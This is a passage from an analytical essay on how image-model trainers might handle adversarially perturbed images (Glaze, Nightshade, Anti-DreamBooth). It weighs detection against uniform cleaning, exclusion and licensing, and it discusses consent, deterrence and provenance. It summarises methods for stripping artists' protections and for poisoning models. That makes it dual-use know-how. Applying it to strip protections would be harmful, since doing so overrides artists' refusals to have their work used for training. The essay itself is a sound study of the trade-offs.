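| DiffPure time on one chip | 1,203 hours | 12 hours |
| Cost at an assumed $2 per chip-hour | $2,406 | $25 |
| Clean images altered | 999,700 | 9,997 |
| Perturbed images left untreated | 0 | 30 |

The selective column does not include the detector's running time. The outlier scan that Huang and colleagues ran on CLIP embeddings would take about 26 chip-minutes for a million images, after roughly 100 chip-hours to train CLIP. LightShed has no published time per image, but any detector that takes less than about 4.3 seconds per image would save time overall, and one pass through an encoder and decoder should be much faster.

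Running DiffPure on a million images would cost about $2,400, which a company can easily afford, so cost is a weak argument for detection at that scale. For the 5.5 billion image-text pairs in the cleaned LAION-5B, DiffPure would take about 6.6 million chip-hours, or $13 million. Compression needs much less computing. If it takes a hundredth of a second per image, one processor core could compress a million images in under three hours, and a detector would save nothing. The reason to compress only the images a detector flags is that compression damages clean ones.

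Cleaning may also leave part of the perturbation's effect in place. Let $q$ be the share that remains, and suppose that the harm from perturbed images simply adds up. Uniform cleaning then leaves harm equal to $300q$ full-strength images. A detector with recall $r$ whose flagged images the trainer drops leaves $300(1-r)$. Dropping flagged images is better when

$$q > 1 - r$$

A detector with 90% recall misses a tenth of the perturbed images, so detection works better than cleaning every image whenever cleaning leaves more than a tenth of the effect. Judging by the similarity scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compression left about 36% of the effect and Safe-Zone Training left none. But these figures come from attacks on individual objects, and none of the cleaning studies above tested Nightshade, the tool that matters most in a large collection.

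The table compares the main options. Some of the entries on training changes are extrapolations, since Styborski and colleagues tested only small sets.

| | Detect, then clean or drop | Compress everything | Regenerate or upscale everything | Change the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the tool | Needed for LightShed, not for outlier or reconstruction checks | None | None, except for cleaners such as GLEAN | None |
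| Computing time per image | Milliseconds for an outlier scan, unpublished for LightShed | Very little | About 4 to 9 seconds for DiffPure | Little, apart from making the masks |
| Damage to clean images | Only to those wrongly flagged | Slight on SD 1.5, severe on SDXL | None to severe | None found for objects, untested for styles |
| Effect of a miss | The image enters training at full strength | No misses, but some of the effect may remain | No misses, but some of the effect may remain | No misses, but some of the effect may remain |
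| Record of perturbed images | A list of suspects | None | None | None |
| Small set | Useful as a warning, but dropping images may leave too few | Practical | Practical | Practical for objects |
| Large collection | Practical if false positives are rare | Cheap, but alters everything | Expensive | Masks needed for every image |

The list of suspected images is useful beyond the training run. A trainer can look up where the images came from, check them again with a better detector, and find out whether their owners objected to training. Uniform cleaning makes the perturbed images look like all the others, so the trainer cannot tell which they were unless somebody kept the original files.

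If only the flagged pictures are cleaned and most of them are by one artist, the marks of compression or upscaling will appear mostly in that artist's work, and the model may learn them as part of the style. Cleaning every picture the same way avoids this. Dropping the flagged pictures would too, but it would leave fewer pictures to train on.

### When nearly every image is perturbed

The case for selective treatment depends on having many clean images that can be left untreated. If a training set consists of twenty pictures by an artist who Glazed them all, even a perfect detector would flag every one. Dropping them would leave nothing to train on, and cleaning them would be no different from cleaning every image without running a detector.

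The share of perturbed images at which uniform treatment starts to pay depends on how much it helps them and how much it hurts clean ones. If it raises the score of perturbed images by $b$ and lowers that of clean ones by $d$, it helps on average when the perturbed share $\pi$ satisfies

$$\pi > \frac{d}{b+d}$$

For compression on Stable Diffusion 1.5, $b$ is 0.16 and $d$ is 0.01, so the threshold is about 6%. This estimate is rough because each training set in the experiment was either all clean or all perturbed. But the share of perturbed images is far above 6% in a protected artist's portfolio, and far below it in a web collection with 300 perturbed images in a million. On SDXL, no share is high enough to justify compressing every image, because compression lowered the scores of perturbed images too.

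In a small training set, a detector mainly helps the trainer decide whether to clean the whole set, and a few flagged images are enough for that.

### Leaving the images as they are

A trainer can also leave every image untreated. Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze often failed under a standard fine-tuning script from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, even when nobody tried to remove the protection. In the comparison with unprotected art, untreated Glazed images averaged 26.5%, while the Glaze team's own evaluation implied at most 10%.

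The scripts differed in their software library, settings and base model. The Glaze team shared a script that used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although their paper describes version 2.1. The two versions have the same encoder, so the encoder cannot explain the gap. The Glaze team's script also produced worse imitations of unprotected art, which may have made the protection look more effective than it was.

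An average of 26.5% is still well below 50%, so Glaze made a difference, though how much depended on the artist. The untreated images reached only 8% for one living artist but 44% for Mucha, nearly as good as unprotected work. Anti-DreamBooth and Mist protected better under the same script.

With a small set, the trainer can fine-tune a model and look at the images it generates. Chen and colleagues point out that a failed DreamBooth run is a sign that the photographs are protected. The test takes perhaps 15 or 20 minutes, and it measures the harm directly, which no detector does. If the generated images look good, any perturbation has done little damage and the set doesn't need cleaning.

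Training on the images to test whether they are perturbed doesn't work for a large model. A full training run is too expensive, and a Nightshade attack on the word "car" might go unnoticed until somebody prompts the model for a car.

### Old perturbations and newer models

Doing nothing about perturbed images may also become safer as image models change. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* observes that protection methods assume a fixed model, and most of the perturbed images now online were made for models from 2022 and 2023. In the tests by Styborski and colleagues, perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 cut the average similarity from 0.41 to 0.16 on version 2.1, but only from 0.35 to 0.33 on SDXL.

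The researchers are unsure why, but one plausible reason is that SDXL has a retrained autoencoder, so a perturbation fitted to the old encoder may no longer move the latent very far.

Cleaning can make a perturbation effective again after it has stopped working. One of the six attacks moves the latent towards a target picture, and images with this perturbation scored 0.30 on SDXL without treatment. After Regen they scored 0.16, although Regen hardly changed the result for clean images. Regen redraws pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model that the perturbation was computed against. It probably turned a hidden distortion of the old model's latent into a visible change in the picture, which SDXL then learned.

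SDXL was released in 2023 and is no longer current. No published study appears to have fine-tuned FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5 on images perturbed for older models. *BlurGuard* (2025) made new perturbations for both models and tested them on image editing, where its method beat earlier protections on nearly all measures. This suggests that an attacker can still target newer models, but it doesn't show whether the Glazed pictures already online affect them.

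According to Hönig and colleagues, Glaze's developers promised better protection against SDXL in the release notes for version 2.0, so the SDXL results above may not hold for recent Glazed images. A trainer who uses a newer model can run a small test of Glaze's effect by Glazing twenty clean pictures, fine-tuning one copy of the model on the originals and another on the Glazed versions, and comparing the images they generate.

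## Whether to exclude, clean or license a flagged image

A flagged image is probably perturbed, and the trainer must decide what to do with it. They can exclude it, clean it, send it to a reviewer, check everything else from the same source, or ask the owner for a licence. Consent matters as well as the time and money each option takes, because many perturbed images come from artists who don't want anyone to train on their work.

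### What exclusion costs

Excluding an image takes no extra computing and wastes little data in a large collection. LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B that many trainers use, has 600 million image-caption pairs. Shan and colleagues found the word "alien" in 0.0087% of its captions, or about 52,000. If 300 of those images were poisoned with Nightshade, excluding them all would remove 0.6% of the images captioned "alien". A false positive rate of 1% would remove about 520 more.

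The damage could be worse than these percentages suggest if the wrongly flagged images are unusual ones, which Shan and colleagues believe are critical for generating rare cases. They did not measure this damage, and reported only how well the attack still worked after they removed the flagged images. The study they cite for the importance of unusual images is about models trained on other models' output.

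Excluding flagged images also does little if the detector is weak. Removing every image the loss filter flagged lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 5%, and removing those the caption filter flagged lowered it by less than 4%.

How many missed samples a model can tolerate depends on how many clean images it has of the same concept. In tests on a model trained from scratch, Nightshade needed poisoned samples equal to about 2% of the related clean images, and the number rose in proportion to the clean data. If a detector misses 30 of 300 poisoned samples for a concept with 1,000 related clean images, the attack still works because it needs only about 20. Adding another 1,000 clean images raises that number to about 40, so a trainer who knows which concept is under attack can dilute the poison that the detector missed. The remaining 30 samples might still do some harm, because Shan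 and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when it worked more than 90% of the time.

Diluting poisoned images with clean ones works much less well after the model has trained on the poisoned images. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples and then trained it on 200,000 clean images, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Once a model is poisoned, the trainer's main remedy is to go back to an older version.

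### Cleaning compared with exclusion

Cleaning keeps the image in the training set, but it may leave part of the perturbation behind or damage the picture. According to the University of Chicago team, noisy upscaling replaces many of a picture's pixels with a diffusion model's predictions, so removing more of Glaze also removes more of the artist's detail. In their tests, the damage was worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast art. A trainer who wants to copy a painter's brushwork may lose some of it.

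Shan and colleagues tested only exclusion, and in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig and colleagues tested only cleaning, so neither study shows which gives the better model. Every image in Hönig and colleagues' training sets was protected, so excluding protected images would have left nothing to train on. A direct test would be to train one model without the flagged images and another with cleaned copies of them.

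A trainer could compare these options by taking twenty clean pictures by one artist and perturbing copies of eight of them. One model would train on the other twelve pictures, a second on those twelve plus the eight perturbed copies after cleaning, and a third on all twenty originals. The difference between the first and third models would show how much the eight pictures improve the results, and the second would show how much of that improvement cleaning recovers. Cleaning would probably work better than exclusion in a set this small, but it could hardly make a noticeable difference to a concept with 52,000 images.

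### Reviewers, sources and licences

A reviewer usually can't confirm a faint perturbation by eye, but can read the caption, look at the account that posted the image, and check whether its owner objects to AI training. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence than a single flag if the detector's mistakes are independent.

Checking the whole account also finds images that the detector missed. If an artist perturbed all 40 pictures in an account and the detector has a recall of 90%, it misses about four. The artist presumably objects to training on those four as well, so the trainer has good reason to drop the entire account. Dropping a whole hosting site because of a few flagged accounts would be excessive, and would let anyone get a site excluded by uploading perturbed images to it.

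A licence can solve both problems, because the owner can give permission and usually still has the unperturbed original. This is practical for someone who wants to train on twenty pictures by one artist, since it takes one message. It is much harder for a web collection. In the earlier example of a million images, 9,997 of the 10,267 flagged images were clean, so most requests would go to people who hadn't perturbed their images, though they might also want to be asked.

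If a flagged photograph shows a person, the photographer may own the copyright, but the person pictured may be the one who ran Anti-DreamBooth on it. A licence from the photographer wouldn't mean that this person agrees to its use in training.

### Whether a perturbation is a refusal

In their reply to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues write that applying Glaze "likely qualifies as an explicit statement of 'opt-out'". This seems right about what the artist wants. A Nightshade job on a computer without a suitable graphics card can take twenty minutes, or five hours if other large programs are open, according to the University of Chicago user guide. Hardly anyone would run one on a painting they were happy to let strangers train on. If the perturbation is a refusal, excluding the image respects the artist's decision, which cleaning it would override.

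A perturbation is a vague refusal, though, because a Glazed file doesn't identify its owner or show which uses the owner objects to. Some artists may mind only a model that copies their style, while others object to any training at all. The signal would also weaken if social media companies perturbed every upload, as Anti-DreamBooth suggests, because a flag would then reflect the company's policy and not one person's decision. An unperturbed image isn't evidence of consent, since its owner may never have heard of these tools.

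Cleaning a flagged image does not always go against the artist's wishes. For example, an artist may want to fine-tune a model on their own work after losing the originals, or may have licensed pictures to a trainer who has only the Glazed copies.

Shan and colleagues also ask whether cleaning is legal. Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, so removing Glaze might be illegal if Glaze is such a measure. They leave the question open. They are computer scientists with a stake in the answer, and their only legal reference is a web article whose title concerns a different issue, the removal of copyright information. Glaze may not count as controlling access, because anyone can still view and download a Glazed picture, even though the copy is less useful for training.

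### Deterrence and the "do-not-train" filter

Nightshade's creators say, in a statement that DailyAI quotes, that their goal is "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until licensing becomes a realistic alternative. They object that other ways to refuse depend on the trainer's goodwill. A website can ask crawlers to stay away through its robots.txt file, and an owner can join an opt-out list, but outsiders can't check whether a trainer complied. In a statement that MediaNama (2024) quotes, the developers say that trainers have disregarded opt-out lists before and can do so without consequences. Opting out may also come too late, even if the company complies. *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (Yacura, 2024) points out that OpenAI's opt-out form removes images only from future datasets.

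Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade would still be useful if trainers learned to detect it, because it would then act as a "do-not-train" filter, with trainers leaving out the poisoned images as their owners wanted. This assumes that trainers exclude the images they detect. The later LightShed also removes the perturbation, and Foerster and colleagues report that it does so effectively for Nightshade. A trainer who uses that step can train on the cleaned image against the owner's wishes.

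The argument is also hard to reconcile with the user guide's advice not to label images as Nightshaded in case trainers filter them out. Filtering suits an artist who only wants to stay out of the training set, but it defeats the aim of making unlicensed scraping risky. Good detection largely removes that risk, leaving artists with the "do-not-train" filter, which protects them only where trainers choose to respect it.

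The strength of the deterrent depends on how much poison costs a trainer compared with licences. Shan and colleagues cite a figure of about $600,000 for training the first version of Stable Diffusion. Licensing all 600 million images in LAION-Aesthetic at one cent each would cost $6 million, so a trainer could lose several runs to poison before licences became cheaper. A company training a more expensive model loses more on each failed run. The comparison also changes if nobody can filter the poison out, because then every run on scraped images might fail. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 samples each, the Fréchet distance between SDXL's images and real pictures rose from 15.0 to 39.6, which is worse than they would expect from a generator built in 2017.

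The Nightshade paper suggests that owners could coordinate their poisoning. Disney, for example, might poison its pictures of Cinderella and agree with other companies on how to poison the concept "mermaid". The paper also reports that several companies in creative industries have talked to the research team about using Nightshade, and that the team informed Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the attack before publishing it.

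### The argument over publishing attacks

Researchers who publish ways to detect or remove perturbations make it easier to ignore an artist's refusal. Hönig and colleagues defend publishing these methods because a weak protection tool can leave artists worse off than no tool. An artist who trusts the tool may post work they would otherwise have kept offline, and forgers can then copy it. Hönig and colleagues add that the tools visibly degrade the art and that artists can't check how well their own style is protected. Patina, the 2026 program that predicts how much protection each setting gives, may partly solve this last problem. Pleimling and colleagues repeated the warning about false security in 2026, after removing several kinds of protection with ordinary image-to-image models and a simple text prompt.

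The University of Chicago team thanked Hönig and colleagues for testing Glaze and for telling them before publication, but disagreed with the conclusion. They compared Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and said they expected artists to update the program and Glaze their pictures again. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a new version of Glaze can't protect copies that other people have already saved, whereas an updated virus scanner protects the whole computer. However, Shan and colleagues never promised permanent protection, and wrote in the original Glaze paper that they were "under no illusion" that it would stay future-proof.

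Much of this disagreement depends on what artists would do without Glaze. Those who would post their work anyway lose little by using it, apart from some time and a few visible marks, but those who would otherwise have kept their work offline take a real risk by posting it. The second group may be large, since many artists in the Glaze team's survey had cut back on posting online or expected to.

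The LightShed researchers make a similar case to Hönig and colleagues. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that creators need to know they are still at risk, and her co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi called the work a chance to "co-evolve defenses" with the artistic community. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) describes LightShed as a wake-up call as well as an attack.

The team's restrictions on access to the code probably stop casual misuse, but are unlikely to stop a company that can build its own version. They also keep the code from people training models who would use it only to exclude artists' work from their training data.

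### Protection or sabotage

Trainers have a legitimate reason to look for poisoned images, since some may be sabotage. But detecting Nightshade in an image doesn't show whether an artist or a saboteur applied it. Patterns across many images may not show this either. According to the University of Chicago user guide, the attack is strongest when Nightshade changes all images of a concept in the same way, so many artists working independently could produce the same pattern as one saboteur using many accounts.

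Excluding a flagged image has the advantage that the trainer doesn't need to know whether an artist or a saboteur perturbed it. Exclusion respects the artist's refusal and stops the saboteur. Cleaning is a poor choice in both cases, because it either overrides the artist's refusal or retains an image supplied by a saboteur who may also have tampered with the caption.

The distinction still matters when the trainer is deciding whether to ask for a licence or investigate an attack. Provenance records, which show where a file came from and what happened to it, can help with this. D Young & Co, summarising a study by the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), divides the technical ways of refusing training into those tied to a web location and those that travel with every copy of a file. Robots.txt is tied to a location, so it doesn't cover a copy on another website, while metadata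 inside the file travels with each copy. Two metadata standards, C2PA and IPTC PLUS, can carry an opt-out, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. A C2PA record can also carry a digital signature that identifies its issuer.

If a flagged image has a signed record with an artist's name and an opt-out, the trainer knows that the owner refuses and whom to ask for a licence. A missing record means little, because many websites strip metadata from uploads. A public register would avoid that problem. CADE's *EUIPO study highlights legal gaps and policy needs in AI and copyright* reports that the EUIPO recommends linked databases where owners could record their opt-outs. IPWatchdog's *EUIPO Will Launch 'Copyright Knowledge Centre' to Help Address Emerging AI Issues* (2025) reports that the EUIPO also believes a licensing market needs opt-outs that work. D Young & Co notes that no single opt-out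 method has become standard, so for now a trainer would have to check several.

Trainers can also keep their own records of the address and date of each download, the file's hash and the detector's score. A flagged picture from a portfolio that has belonged to the same illustrator for ten years is probably protected art, while one that replaced a different file soon after the domain changed hands deserves investigation. These records are less help if a saboteur collects pictures that artists have already treated with Nightshade and reposts them elsewhere. The trainer would then have to find the original posting to learn which artist had refused to let the picture be used for training.
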